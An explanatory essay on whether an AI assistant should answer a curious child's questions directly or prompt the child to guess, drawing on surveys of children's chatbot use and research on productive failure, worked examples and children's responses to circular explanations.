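# Should an AI assistant answer a curious child directly or prompt them to reason?

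## The choice an assistant faces when a child asks why

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that replies in ordinary language to what people type or say to it. Children use these programs for homework, for company and to find things out. When a child asks a question, the assistant can explain the answer or first get the child to think by asking for a guess or offering a clue. A parent decides which to do by looking at the child, but an assistant's developers have to write a rule in advance for children they will never meet.

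Suppose a seven-year-old asks, "Why is the sky blue?" An assistant has at least six replies open to it.

1. A direct answer: "Sunlight looks white, but it has all the colours of the rainbow mixed up in it. When it comes through the air, the air bounces the blue light around much more than the red. So blue light reaches your eyes from all over the sky."
2. An answer with an invitation: the same explanation, and then, "Next time there's a sunset, look at the colours near the sun. Why might they be different?"
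3. A request for a guess, then the answer: "What's your guess?" and, whatever the child replies, the explanation in the next message.
4. A hint: "Here's a clue. Sunlight has every colour of the rainbow in it. What might the air be doing to the blue part?"
5. A run of Socratic questions: "What colour does sunlight look to you?", then "Have you ever seen it split into colours?", then "What could happen when light bumps into air?", and so on until the child arrives at the explanation.
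6. A referral: "That's a great question to ask your mum or dad."

A *direct answer* gives the explanation or solution at once. It takes a few seconds to hear, and the child only has to follow it. A direct answer can still be a bad one, such as "The sky is blue because blue is the colour skies are." This is a *circular explanation*, a reply that restates the question as if it were a reason, and it explains nothing. Inviting the child to watch a sunset makes a direct answer one sentence longer, and the child can ignore the invitation. A child who accepts it has something to look at and a reason to come back.

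Asking a child to guess adds a turn to the conversation. "What's your guess?" is a *pedagogical question*, meaning that the person asking already knows the answer and asks to help the other person learn. The child gets to put an idea into words, and the assistant can use it to adjust the explanation. A child who thinks the sky reflects the sea needs a slightly different explanation from one who has no idea. But some children will have no guess to offer, and some will leave before the assistant's second message.

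A hint requires more effort from the child, and one hint is often too few. Tutors therefore prepare a *hint ladder*, a sequence of hints in which each gives more help than the last and the final one is the answer, so that a child who is still stuck after the earlier hints can move on. *Socratic tutoring*, in which the tutor guides a learner to an answer through a series of questions, is the most demanding of the six options. It might take half a dozen exchanges, which is a lot of typing for a seven-year-old, and the child can be wrong at every one. In this case the questions would also have to supply the physics, since nothing in a seven-year-old's experience shows that air scatters blue light more than red.

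Referring a child to someone who knows them may lead to the best conversation of all, but it may also leave the child without an answer. *Different but complementary*, an essay from the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, a research centre on children's media, points out that children do not always have an engaging companion on hand for their "why" and "how" questions. A child's father may be at work, or he may not know why the sky is blue either.

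### Curiosity questions and practice tasks

The question about the sky is a *curiosity question*, one a child asks because they want to know the answer. "Why do cats purr?" is another. A ten-year-old who types in 5/6 − 1/3 from a worksheet is asking for help with a *practice task*, an exercise meant to build a skill, so doing the work matters more than having the answer. The pupil has to notice that sixths and thirds are pieces of different sizes, rename 1/3 as 2/6, subtract to get 3/6 and simplify to 1/2. The teacher already has the answer, and an assistant that supplies it takes away the work, which is the only part of the exercise that would have helped the pupil.

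A child who asks about the sky wants the explanation itself, and no teacher is checking whether the child can work it out alone.

Most of the evidence against direct answers comes from practice tasks, and much of it from adults. A typical experiment gives one group solutions and another group hints or nothing, then tests everyone without help. Researchers usually report the difference between groups in *standard deviations* (SDs), a measure of spread that puts results from different tests on a common scale. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.5 SD lifts an average student above about 69% of the comparison group. In this research, *productive struggle* means working on a problem before being taught its solution, in a way that improves later learning. *Dependence* means that earlier help makes learners do worse or give up sooner when they work without it.

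Such results may not carry over to a child's question about the sky, for several reasons. The pupil practising fractions has usually had lessons on common denominators and so has something to recall, while the seven-year-old has had no lessons on light. An unaided test is a fair measure of whether fractions practice worked, but a good answer about the sky might lead to a better grasp of light or another question the next day, and a test of unaided problem-solving would measure neither. A pupil who asks for the answer to a worksheet may also simply want to be finished, so a tutor who withholds it is working against that wish for the pupil's own good. A curious child already wants to understand, as a tutor would hope, and can drop the conversation if it becomes tiresome.

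The results may still carry over to children who ask out of curiosity. A child could well remember an explanation better after guessing first, whatever the reason for asking. But a finding about adults doing algebra can only suggest this, and establishing it would require evidence from children asking curiosity questions.

The wording of a question does not settle whether a child is practising or curious. "Why is the sky blue?" can appear on a science worksheet, and a pupil halfway through a set of fractions may want to know why the bottom numbers have to match. An assistant that treats every question as practice will hold back answers that children needed or could not have worked out, an error called *over-withholding*. If it treats them all as curiosity, it will do pupils' homework for them, and when it gives away a solution it was instructed to hold back, the error is called *answer leakage*.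 Developers who want to count both errors over thousands of conversations often use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's replies against a written rubric.

The assistant also has to judge who is asking, and many conversations contain no *age cues*. An age cue is anything in a conversation or its settings that suggests how old the user is, such as a mention of a Year 2 teacher or a profile that a parent has set up.

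### What children take to AI

Many children put questions to AI chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), a publication from the UK's communications regulator, reports that eight in 10 children use them, compared with two thirds of adults. The survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the Irish online-safety organisation Children of the Digital Age. Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among those users, 53% said they used one for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Children could give more than one reason.

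Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily. It applies the 81% figure to ages 11 to 17, while Children of the Digital Age applies it to ages 8 to 17. If the narrower range is right, the figure covers hardly any children of primary-school age, and neither range includes seven-year-olds.

An earlier Ofcom report from 2026 found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds said they use AI, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The gap between 56% and 81% is poor evidence of growth because "using AI" and "using a chatbot in the last six months" are different questions. Australian figures resemble the later British one. *Who's Raising Our Children* (Leaver, 2026) reports that the country's eSafety Commissioner surveyed 1,950 people aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 and found that 78% had used an AI assistant, about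 a fifth of them at least daily. They used the assistants mainly for practical jobs such as writing, editing and looking up information.

Surveys like these show that the audience exists, but a percentage for homework doesn't show how often the same children ask why cats purr. Observing them helps answer that. In a 2019 study, before the current chatbots, Lovato, Piper and Wartella placed a voice assistant in the homes of 18 families with children aged five and six for two weeks. The children often asked for facts, about science or the weather for instance, and they also asked the device how old it was and what its favourite colour was. Speech matters at that age because it lets a child who cannot yet read well look something up alone.

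Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden have since tested whether children would choose a modern chatbot or their own parent to answer questions. Kim Astor, Katja Kallin, Adam Ström and Gustaf Gredebäck published the experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. Thirty-five six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds each chatted with ChatGPT's voice mode for about five minutes and saw a short demonstration. The researchers then asked each child 21 questions. For each question, the child had to choose either ChatGPT, on a tablet, or their parent, on a phone in a nearby room, and only the chosen source answered.

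Seven of the questions were factual, such as how far it is to the moon. Seven were personal, such as what the child's first word was. The other seven were about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything. Scores ranged from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to +7, for a child who always chose the AI.

| Type of question | Six-year-olds, average | Eight-year-olds, average |
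|---|---|---|
| Factual | +2.23 | +2.09 |
| About other people | +2.74 | +2.83 |
| Personal | −2.60 | −4.26 |

A score of +2.23 means choosing the AI for between four and five of the seven questions, so the children leaned towards the AI for facts but still chose their parents for some questions. Scores for questions about other people were slightly higher, but not significantly so. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Most of the children (82%) said that the AI could make mistakes.

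The experiment shows that children of about the right age will take factual questions to an AI even with a willing parent in the next room. It may be less relevant to a child's own question about the sky, because the researchers supplied the questions and a child may not have cared how far away the moon is. The children all came from one Swedish university city, had more time to get used to the AI than to the parent's side of the set-up, and may have enjoyed the novelty. The researchers did not ask them why they chose as they did.

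The instructions given to ChatGPT matter more here than any of those limits. The researchers told it to answer in a way suitable for a child of six or eight and to ask no follow-up questions. These children therefore preferred an AI that had been told to give direct, age-appropriate answers. It is unknown whether they would still have chosen it if it had kept asking for their guesses.

Children's preference for learning from devices is older than chatbots. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) offered 30 children aged five and six the choice of learning about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or a person. The children preferred the device but did not trust it more than the person.

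Children also ask questions for reasons other than curiosity or practice. In *Ask Me Anything* (2025), a study of a chatbot tailored to children's ages, a seventh-grader called Shandra asked how big a T. rex is and which dinosaur can fly. She already knew the answers and was checking the chatbot. When its answers were right, she decided she could rely on it. Replying "What do you think?" would have been useless to her, because it wouldn't have shown whether the chatbot knew the answers.

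### Two opposed worries

One worry is that answers on demand will weaken children's thinking. A child who can always get an answer in seconds has little reason to make the effort to guess, look for evidence or put up with not knowing for a while. Parents and encyclopaedias also give direct answers, but parents get tired and encyclopaedias take time to consult, whereas an assistant is available for every question. A related worry is that children may trust the answers too readily. In DIGIT's account of the earlier Ofcom report, few children questioned the accuracy of what AI produced. This is compatible with the Uppsala result, since a child can know that a source makes mistakes and still not check it.

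The opposite worry is that withheld answers will teach children that asking is pointless. A child who asks why the sky is blue and gets a question back hasn't yet learned anything about the sky, only that asking leads to more work. If this happens often enough, the child may stop asking or move to a source that simply tells them. Observations of young children give this worry some support, since explanations seem to satisfy them and non-answers do not. The effect would be worst for children with few other people to ask. The *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), from the British online-safety charity Internet Matters, lists a non-judgemental space to ask questions among the benefits of chatbots. It also found that 12% of the children who use chatbots do so because they have no one else to speak with. These children could easily feel tested if a chatbot replied to their question with "What do you think?"

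Both worries are about habits that would form over months or years, so a single conversation reveals little about either. They can both be justified, even for the same child on the same afternoon, because they apply most strongly to different questions. A pupil who knows about common denominators can work out 5/6 − 1/3 in a minute if the assistant holds back the answer. But a seven-year-old who asks why the sky is blue will be left without an explanation if the assistant withholds it, unless the child already knows enough to reason from.

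## Deciding whether the child can work it out

An assistant can check three things before it replies, including how much the child already knows. These checks are an inference from research on teaching, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. Purpose: does the child want to know the answer, or need practice in finding it?
2. Reach: could the child get to the answer from what they know or can observe?
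3. Risk: is a wrong guess harmless?

How long the assistant can reasonably hold back an answer depends on why the child is asking. It can withhold the solution to a practice task as long as the child is making progress. When the child is asking out of curiosity, the assistant may ask for a guess first, but it should give the explanation in its next message.

A child who knows too little to reason toward an answer can only guess blindly or give up, so the assistant should explain it, even if the question comes from a worksheet. Safety overrides every other consideration. If a child asks whether the ice on a pond is thick enough to stand on, the assistant should immediately tell them to stay off it. It should be just as direct when a child asks about eating berries or taking medicines.

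| Question | Purpose | Within reach? | Wrong guess harmless? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | To know | No | Yes | Direct answer |
| Why does ice float? | To know | Partly | Yes | Direct answer, with something to try |
| Why does the moon seem to follow our car? | To know | Yes, with one extra fact | Yes | A clue or a request for a guess, then the answer |
| What is 5/6 − 1/3? | To practise | Yes, after lessons on common denominators | Yes | A hint, or the method if the pupil has not had those lessons |

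A child can work out only part of why ice floats from what they can see in a kitchen. They can see that a large block of wood floats while a small pebble sinks, so weight alone doesn't determine what floats. They can also mark the water level on a plastic bottle, freeze it and find that the ice stands above the mark. The same water now takes up more room, so ice is lighter for its size than liquid water. But no kitchen experiment will show that water expands when it freezes because of how its molecules arrange themselves. The child would also have to wait hours for the bottle to freeze.

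The moon is a better candidate for a clue, because the child is probably sitting in the car, where they can see lamp posts rush past and distant hills slide by slowly. They can tell from this that the farther away something is, the less it seems to move. The only fact they may lack is that the moon is hundreds of thousands of kilometres away. Once they know that, they can work out that driving a few kilometres barely changes where the moon appears.

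A common mistake on the fractions exercise is to subtract the tops and then the bottoms, which gives 4/3. A pupil who knows what fractions mean can see that this answer is wrong, since taking a piece away from 5/6 cannot leave more than 5/6. That pupil can use a hint, but one who has never met common denominators would be better off seeing a similar problem solved in full, such as 3/4 − 1/2 = 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4, and then trying their own.

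*Explanation-seeking curiosity in childhood* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2020), a review of research on why children seek explanations, distinguishes between getting an explanation by trying something out and getting one by asking someone. Children cannot easily experiment on germs or the moon, so asking may be their only way to learn about such things. By the age of six, children already ask about things they cannot observe and directly explore the things they can. If they do the same when an assistant is available, many of the questions it receives will be ones they could not have investigated themselves. The moon question is an exception because it concerns how the moon looks from a moving car, which the child can compare with how other things look.

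### Trying a problem before being taught

Many teachers think children should attempt a problem before anyone explains it. *Why successful problem solving is like the TV show "Chopped"* (Korbey, 2026) describes productive struggle as a common elementary-school practice in which lessons begin with problem-solving exercises. The best-known research on it concerns *productive failure*, a teaching method that Manu Kapur of ETH Zurich developed. Students first attempt a problem that requires an idea they have not learned, and most fail. The teacher then uses their attempts to explain the idea.

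*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes an experiment that Kapur published in 2012. The participants were 133 students aged 14 and 15 at a public school in Singapore, none of whom had studied standard deviation. One group of classes began with a problem about three footballers, and the students had 40 minutes to invent a formula showing which of them had scored most consistently over 20 years. Each player averaged 14 goals a year, with a worst year of 9 and a best of 19, so the students could not rank them by average or range. They needed to consider how far each year's total was from the average. By standard deviation, Dave Backhand is the most consistent, at about 2.4 goals, against 2.6 and 3.4 for the others.

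None of the groups found the standard formula or any other that worked properly. Each group made about six attempts, using averages, graphs and differences between years. Their teacher then compared these attempts with one another, taught the standard formula and set three practice problems. In the other classes, the same teacher explained the formula first, with worked examples, and the students worked on the footballer problem afterwards. All the classes had four 50-minute lessons.

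On a test the next day, the students who had struggled first were better at explaining why the formula takes the form it does and at adapting it to a problem they hadn't been taught to solve. They were no worse at calculating a standard deviation. But Kapur assigned whole classes to each method, so differences between the classes could have contributed to the result.

Kapur and Roll attribute the benefit to four processes. Students recall what they already know and discover where it falls short, they notice which features of the problem matter, they explain what those features do, and the lesson then combines them into the idea being taught. For instance, a student who added up each footballer's ups and downs might have realised that a longer career would produce a bigger total. When the teacher later divides by the number of years, that student would understand why. Students who made more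 attempts learned more, as this account predicts, but able students might both make more attempts and score higher for other reasons.

Sinha and Kapur's 2021 meta-analysis pooled results from 166 comparisons between solving problems first and receiving instruction first, with more than 12,000 participants. Kapur and Roll report that students who tried the problem first scored 0.36 standard deviations (SD) higher on understanding and on applying ideas to new problems (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). A gain of that size would move an average student above about 64% of the comparison group. The order made no detectable difference to skill with procedures (−0.03 SD).

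Sinha and Kapur scored each study on seven features of productive failure, such as whether the problem allowed several approaches and whether the teacher built on the students' own attempts. Studies with more of these features found larger benefits, up to 0.58 SD. But the highest-scoring studies were mostly classroom comparisons without random assignment, and the tightly controlled experiments had far fewer of the features, so it is hard to know how much of the larger benefit came from the lesson design.

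Age matters more for an assistant that talks to children. Pupils in second to fifth grade, roughly seven to eleven years old, did better on average with instruction first, by 0.09 SD. That difference is tiny, but it gives no reason to expect younger children to share the older students' gain. The children came up with several ideas in 18 of the 25 comparisons at this age, so they were not simply stuck. Sinha and Kapur suggest that these ideas may have had little to do with what the lesson then taught. They also point out that studies of younger children followed the recommended design less closely.

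Better lesson design has not clearly made it more useful for children to try a problem before being taught. In an experiment with 228 fifth graders, researchers taught equivalent fractions by comparing typical pupil solutions with the correct one, as productive failure recommends, and had some children work in pairs. Those who tried the problem first understood no more afterwards than those who had the lesson first. In two randomised experiments on energy-efficient lighting, with 64 and 71 Year 5 pupils, those taught first did better on problems similar to the ones in the lesson.

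Kapur and Roll, who advocate the method, advise teachers to save it for three to five important ideas a semester, and their own design work on a single problem often takes two or three rounds. An assistant that answered every "why" with "What do you think?" would be doing something quite different, with questions that nobody had designed for the purpose.

### The case for explaining first

*Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) argues that beginners should receive a full explanation because they lack the knowledge to search for one productively. The paper bases this on the difference between working memory, where conscious thinking happens, and long-term memory, where people store what they have learned. Working memory can hold perhaps four to seven new items, and people may be able to work on only two or three of them at once. These limits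 do not apply to familiar material. An expert chess player can reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look by recognizing patterns stored in long-term memory, but does no better than a beginner when the pieces are placed randomly.

Searching for a solution uses working memory without necessarily adding anything to long-term memory. A child trying to deduce why the sky is blue would have to keep several unfamiliar ideas about light and air in mind at once. A direct answer contains the same ideas, but the child does not have to search for them while trying to understand them.

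Kirschner and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from *worked examples*, problems shown with every step of the solution. In Sweller and Cooper's 1985 experiments, algebra students who studied worked examples learned more than students who solved equivalent problems themselves. Other researchers have repeated the result with many kinds of learners and in many subjects. Kirschner and colleagues also cite a science-learning experiment by Klahr and Nigam, in which students learned much more from direct instruction than from discovery. The few students who discovered the principle themselves understood it no better than those who had been taught it.

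The advantage of worked examples shrinks as learners gain knowledge and eventually reverses, a pattern called the *expertise reversal effect*. Once a pupil knows how to subtract fractions, reading another solution is redundant, and their time is better spent solving the problem without that guidance.

Judging an assistant by whether children enjoy it poses a further difficulty. Kirschner and colleagues describe a 1982 review in which Clark found that less able learners who chose a less guided version of a course tended to like it even though they learned less. Children might likewise enjoy a string of guiding questions without learning much from it.

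Much of this evidence comes from students who never got a proper explanation, so it does not directly count against Kapur's method, in which students always get one. A more direct test uses the same worked example and problem and changes only their order. Several such experiments found better results when the example came first, which is hard to reconcile with the overall result of Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis. The results may differ because a worked example is not adapted to what the student tried, whereas a good productive-failure lesson is built around it.

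Showing a child the solution can fail too. VanLehn et al. (2007) recount a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which tutors helped young children learn to assemble a puzzle. The children gained most when the tutor gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on demonstrating the whole assembly and then asking the child to copy it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". However, the children were learning a skill and had the pieces in their hands, so the result applies more to helping with fractions than to answering questions about the sky.

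### Conditions that reconcile the two sides

Both sides want learners to end up with a correct explanation and disagree mainly about when it should come. Their findings are compatible if an early attempt helps only under certain conditions. The learner must know enough to make a start and to notice when an attempt falls short, as a pupil can with 4/3. The problem should allow more than one sensible approach, and an explanation that addresses the learner's attempt must follow. Trying first helps with understanding an idea but has no advantage for carrying out a procedure. Most of the favourable evidence comes from secondary-school pupils and undergraduates.

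On this reading, productive failure gives little support for withholding the answer to 5/6 − 1/3, because the exercise is a procedure the pupil has probably already been taught. The better argument is that practice helps people retain a method they have recently learned. *After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term problem-solving performance* (2025), an experiment in several primary-school classrooms, compared pupils who solved practice problems with pupils who studied worked examples. The two groups performed about equally well five minutes later, but the pupils who had solved problems did better after a week. An assistant that judged its help by the pupil's performance on the next question would miss this difference.

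Koedinger and Aleven call the general problem of when instruction should give help and when it should withhold it the *assistance dilemma*. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a summary from the research centre associated with their work, describes how students given too little help may flounder, become frustrated and waste time, while those given too much may stop engaging or fail to form lasting memories. Koedinger and Aleven think researchers should identify the ways help can vary and then find the best amount for a given goal and a given student's knowledge, rather than expect either giving or withholding help to be best in every case.

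A tutoring program for fractions can estimate what a pupil already knows from their previous answers. An assistant talking to a child for the first time often has only one sentence to go on. If the child needs help with a fractions exercise, the assistant can ask to see what they have tried, which takes little extra effort because the child has to write something down anyway. How to design the hints that follow is a separate problem, which trials of AI tutors address.

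With a curiosity question, withholding the answer is riskier, because the child can leave having learned nothing. It may also help less, because the child has already done some of the thinking that a prompt is meant to start. Jirout (2020), in *Supporting Early Scientific Thinking Through Curiosity*, argues that asking a question is constructive. To ask why the sky is blue, a child has to notice a gap in what they know, which brings related knowledge to mind. The child can then store the answer with that knowledge, even if someone simply gives it to them.

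Jirout also argues that children learn more from figuring something out than from being told, and recommends giving them opportunities to explore. Both claims are plausible, and together they favour prompting the child when there is something to explore and answering directly when there is not. But Jirout's article is a perspective piece that does not test whether a child who has already asked a question gains anything further by guessing at the answer, and Jirout calls for more research on how curiosity leads to learning.

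If the assistant cannot tell whether a curious child could work something out, it should answer. A child who can't work it out and gets only a question in reply may not come back for the explanation. Answering a child who could have worked it out takes away one chance to reason, but the assistant can still offer another by inviting the child to try something afterwards.

### What young children learn by explaining

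More direct evidence about young children comes from experiments in which an adult asks them to explain something they have just seen. In *Selective effects of explanation on learning during early childhood*, Legare and Lombrozo (2014) showed children aged three to six a toy with interlocking gears and a crank that turned a fan. They asked some children to explain how it worked and others to observe it. An experimenter later removed a gear and asked the children to choose a replacement.

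Children who had explained the toy were more likely to pick a gear that would work, even if it looked different from the missing one. They were also better at building a working arrangement of their own. Children who had not explained were better at remembering the missing gear's colour. UT Austin's account of the research, *Coming Up with Explanations Helps Children Develop Cause-and-Effect Thinking Skills, Study Shows* (2014), reports that the advantage in understanding cause and effect appeared in every age group, and that explaining did not improve memory for details such as size and shape and could harm it.

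The paper's first study is stronger than its second. In the first, Legare and Lombrozo assigned children to explain or observe. In the second, they gave an open-ended prompt and grouped the children by whether they explained, so the explainers may already have understood machines better.

Walker and colleagues found a similar trade-off with preschool children and a toy that some blocks activated. *Asking "why?" and "what if?"*, a review of such experiments by Walker and Nyhout (2020), describes how an experimenter showed the children that one block had a hidden part and asked which of two other blocks had the same part. One looked like the first block but did not activate the toy, and the other looked different but did. Children who had explained why blocks worked were more likely to choose the one that activated the toy, while those who had only reported what happened relied more on appearance.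 But the explainers were worse at remembering the stickers on the blocks.

Explaining can help children learn from stories as well as mechanical toys. In another experiment in Walker and Nyhout's review, an adult read stories to five- and six-year-olds, stopping now and then to ask some of them why something had happened and others only whether it had happened. The children who were asked why were better at recognising the moral and applying it elsewhere.

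Prompting children to explain does not affect their reasoning at every age on every task. In an experiment about a garden with two patches of sick plants, one kind of soil could have made both patches sick, or each could have had a separate cause. Five-year-olds who were prompted to explain were more likely to favour the single cause. Prompting made no difference to four-year-olds, who had no preference, or to six-year-olds, who preferred the single cause anyway.

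Children can also make mistakes because they prefer explanations that fit what they already believe. In *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, Walker and colleagues tested 114 five-year-olds, again using blocks that activated a toy. Children of this age tend to expect size to matter more than colour. In the paper's third study, colour predicted the toy's behaviour every time and size predicted it only 75% of the time. Children who were asked to explain were more likely than the others to choose size. Being asked had led them to favour their earlier belief over the pattern that fitted all the evidence.

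These experiments support asking a child to reason about something in front of them, such as the lamp posts and hills outside a car window. They offer much less support for asking a child to guess why the sky is blue, because the child has not seen air scatter light the way the children in the experiments had seen the toy working. Children in the comparison groups watched, described or reported what happened, and nobody gave them the explanation. The experiments therefore show that explaining can teach a child more about causes than describing does, but they cannot show that it teaches more than a clear direct answer.

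A child's existing beliefs also complicate the check for risk. A wrong guess about why the moon seems to follow the car won't injure anyone, but a five-year-old who answers "because it likes us" has put an existing belief into words and may hold on to it. If the assistant asks for a guess, its next message has to respond to that guess. It could point out that the moon would also seem to follow a car going the other way, and it can't follow both.

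## Giving an explanation that answers the question

An assistant that answers a child directly still has to avoid circular explanations and other replies that explain nothing. Psychologists have recorded how children as young as two respond to these replies and to real explanations.

### What children do after a reply

According to New America's *Why Ask Why*, researchers long believed that children did not understand cause and effect until they were between five and eight, so they assumed young children asked "why" mainly to prolong a conversation. Brandy Frazier, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman tested this assumption in two studies published in 2009. They reasoned that any friendly reply should satisfy a child who only wants to keep talking, while a child who wants an explanation should keep trying until they get one.

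One study used transcripts of six children, aged two to four, talking at home with parents, siblings and visitors. Live Science reports that the 580 or so transcripts contained more than 3,100 "how" and "why" questions, including "How can snakes hear if they don't have ears?" The children got an explanation about 37% of the time. They were more than four times as likely to ask a follow-up question after an explanation as after a reply that explained nothing. They were more than twice as likely to repeat their question after a non-explanation as after an explanation.

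At home, adults choose when to explain, and they may do it when everyone has time to talk and a child might ask more questions anyway. The other study dealt with this problem by giving the adults a script. Forty-two children aged three to five saw things odd enough to make them ask questions, such as a box of crayons that were all red and a storybook about a child who poured orange juice on his cereal. When a child asked why the boy did that, the adult either explained, "He thought it was milk in the pitcher," or gave a non-explanation, "I like to put milk on my cereal."

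| What the child did | After an explanation | After a non-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, nodded or said "oh" | Nearly 30% | Just under 13% |
| Asked the same question again | 1% | More than 20% |

The remark about milk is friendly and about breakfast, so it should have satisfied a child who only wanted to chat. Medical Xpress' *When preschoolers ask questions, they want explanations* (2009) reports that children who got non-explanations were also more likely to come up with their own explanation.

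Both samples were small, and the 42 preschoolers were mostly of European American descent. Frazier told New America that children in other cultures may prefer to find things out by watching closely or handling an object. The studies also compared explanations with replies that explained nothing, so they show that a child who asks why wants an explanation. They did not test whether asking for a guess just before explaining does any harm, which is what an assistant's developers most need to know.

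Young children can remember explanations they ask for, despite the common objection that they forget direct answers. In *Young Children Prefer and Remember Satisfying Explanations*, Frazier, Gelman and Wellman (2016) gave 69 four- and five-year-olds replies that varied in how much they explained, including some that explained nothing, and then tested their recall. The children consistently recalled explanations well but usually failed to recall non-explanations. Their satisfaction also varied with how much the reply explained. However, remembering an explanation is easier than understanding it, and these children might have remembered even more if they had guessed first.

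### Answers at home

Parents sometimes reply to a question by asking the child to answer it, as an assistant does when it says "What do you think?" In *Question, Explanation, Follow-Up*, Kurkul and Corriveau counted how often this happened in the homes of 37 four-year-olds and examined what the children did next. The children wore vests with wireless microphones for two days, giving about 300 minutes of conversation each. The recordings were more than 30 years old when the study came out in 2017.

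Adults turned "how" and "why" questions back on the child about 14% of the time. When one child asked, "How come you keep coughing?", the adult replied, "What happens when water goes down your throat the wrong way?" The study reports children's reactions to 20 such replies. The child offered an explanation seven times, persisted with the question or disagreed four times, and did not react nine times. Twenty reactions are too few to support a rule, but they suggest that turning a question back prompts some children to reason and gets no reaction from many others.

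Silence is hard to interpret, however, since children also didn't react to about 70% of the explanations they received, probably because many of them had what they wanted. Whether they persisted is more informative. They did so after 34% of the replies that didn't explain and only 3% of those that did.

Kurkul and Corriveau mainly studied differences between families. They compared 19 middle-income families with 18 lower-income ones, classified by education as well as income. About 12% of the children's questions in each group were "how" or "why" questions, but the replies differed between the two.

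| | Middle-income families | Lower-income families |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the children asked | 684 | 388 |
| Replies to "how" and "why" questions that gave an explanation | 40% | 21% |
| Explanations that were not circular | 78% | 48% |
| Times the child offered an explanation after an adult failed to | 26% | 2.5% |

The bottom row comes from the paper's table of reactions. The paper's text gives 39.1% and 0% for the same comparison, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is the same in both. The percentages for circularity are based on only about 20 explanations from the lower-income families. The researchers also pooled everything the children said, so a few talkative children could strongly affect the results.

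Kurkul and Corriveau suggest that children who seldom get useful replies may gradually stop asking questions. Their own data offer little support for this, since children whose caregivers gave a larger share of satisfactory replies did not ask a significantly larger share of information-seeking questions. However, they cite earlier research by Hart and Risley, which found that children asked fewer questions of people who repeatedly gave them unsatisfactory responses such as prohibitions. Being told "not now" is harsher than being asked for a guess, so an assistant's prompts might not have the same effect.

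It is also unclear why the lower-income caregivers explained less. Some may not have known the answer or had time to work it out. Kurkul and Corriveau warn against treating the difference as a deficiency, because children can learn about causes in other ways, such as listening in on adults.

The children in lower-income families were more likely to say nothing after a reply that failed to explain. This is a reason for an assistant to give a proper explanation in its first reply, since waiting for a complaint would serve these children worst.

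### Circular answers that children accept

"I like to put milk on my cereal" obviously doesn't explain why someone else put orange juice on theirs. A circular explanation is harder to notice because it addresses the question and includes the word "because". Earlier research on how children decide whom to learn from had mostly tested simpler things, such as whether a person names an object correctly. Corriveau and Kurkul (2015) found this surprising because preschoolers progress from "what" and "where" questions to "why" and "how" questions, which need longer answers.

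*Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning* (Mills, Danovitch and colleagues, 2017) tested whether children notice when an explanation is circular. Fifty-three children aged about six, eight and ten heard questions about unfamiliar animals, such as "Why do pangolins climb trees?" The circular reply was that there are trees around for them to climb, and the real explanation was that they eat insects that live in trees. The children heard one reply to each question and rated it on a five-point scale from two thumbs down to two thumbs up. Later, they heard circular and real explanations in pairs and chose the better one.

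The eight- and ten-year-olds rated real explanations clearly higher than circular ones. The six-year-olds' ratings of the two did not differ reliably, but they chose the real explanation more often than chance when they could compare both. Only the ten-year-olds rated circular explanations below the middle of the scale.

In a second experiment, with 87 children and "how" questions, all three age groups rated real explanations higher than circular ones, but no group rated the circular ones below the middle of the scale. A few children in the studies protested with comments like "that doesn't answer the question!", but most treated the circular replies as passable. Mills and colleagues suspect that keeping an unfamiliar question in mind leaves a child with little attention for judging the reply.

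An assistant normally gives one reply at a time, which makes it harder for a six-year-old to notice that an explanation is circular. The child may accept it and move on, and anyone reading the conversation later would see no sign of trouble. Developers therefore have to check explanations themselves instead of relying on children's ratings.

### Whether poor answers make children curious

After rating explanations in the first experiment, the children could take home cards with facts about the animals. They took an average of five from a set of eight different cards. Among the 30 eight- and ten-year-olds who did this part, those who rated circular explanations lower tended to take more cards (r = −.43).

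*r* is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two measures do not rise or fall together. A correlation of −.43 is moderate, but with 30 children the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.1 to −.7. Mills and colleagues left the six-year-olds out of this analysis because they had not reliably told good explanations from bad. With them included, the correlation was −.22, which could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, it was −.24 across all three ages.

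The correlation does not show that an assistant can make children curious by giving them poor answers. Every child heard both circular and real explanations, so the researchers did not compare children who had received poor answers with children who had received good ones. The children differed in how harshly they judged the poor answers, and a child who already loves animals might both notice an empty explanation and want more cards. Allowing for verbal intelligence barely changed the result in the second experiment (r = −.21), but the researchers did not measure how curious the children were beforehand.

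The children's choice of cards supports the same conclusion. In the second experiment, they were as interested in animals whose questions had received real explanations as in those whose questions had received empty answers. If an empty answer about pangolins had made a child curious about them, that child should have been especially keen on the pangolin card.

A later experiment is better evidence about the effect of the reply itself. In *I Want to Know More!*, Mills, Sands and colleagues (2019) gave 81 children aged seven to ten a tablet app with questions and explanations about 12 animals. After rating an explanation, a child could ask for more information or pick another animal. Children were more likely to ask for more after a circular explanation than after one that described how something worked.

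But a child who asks for more after a circular explanation is probably still trying to get the original question answered. A good explanation might have satisfied the child or led to a more interesting question. The app also gave more information whenever a child asked for it, whereas a child whose assistant has just failed to explain something has less reason to expect that asking again will work.

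### What a reply leaves the child wanting to know

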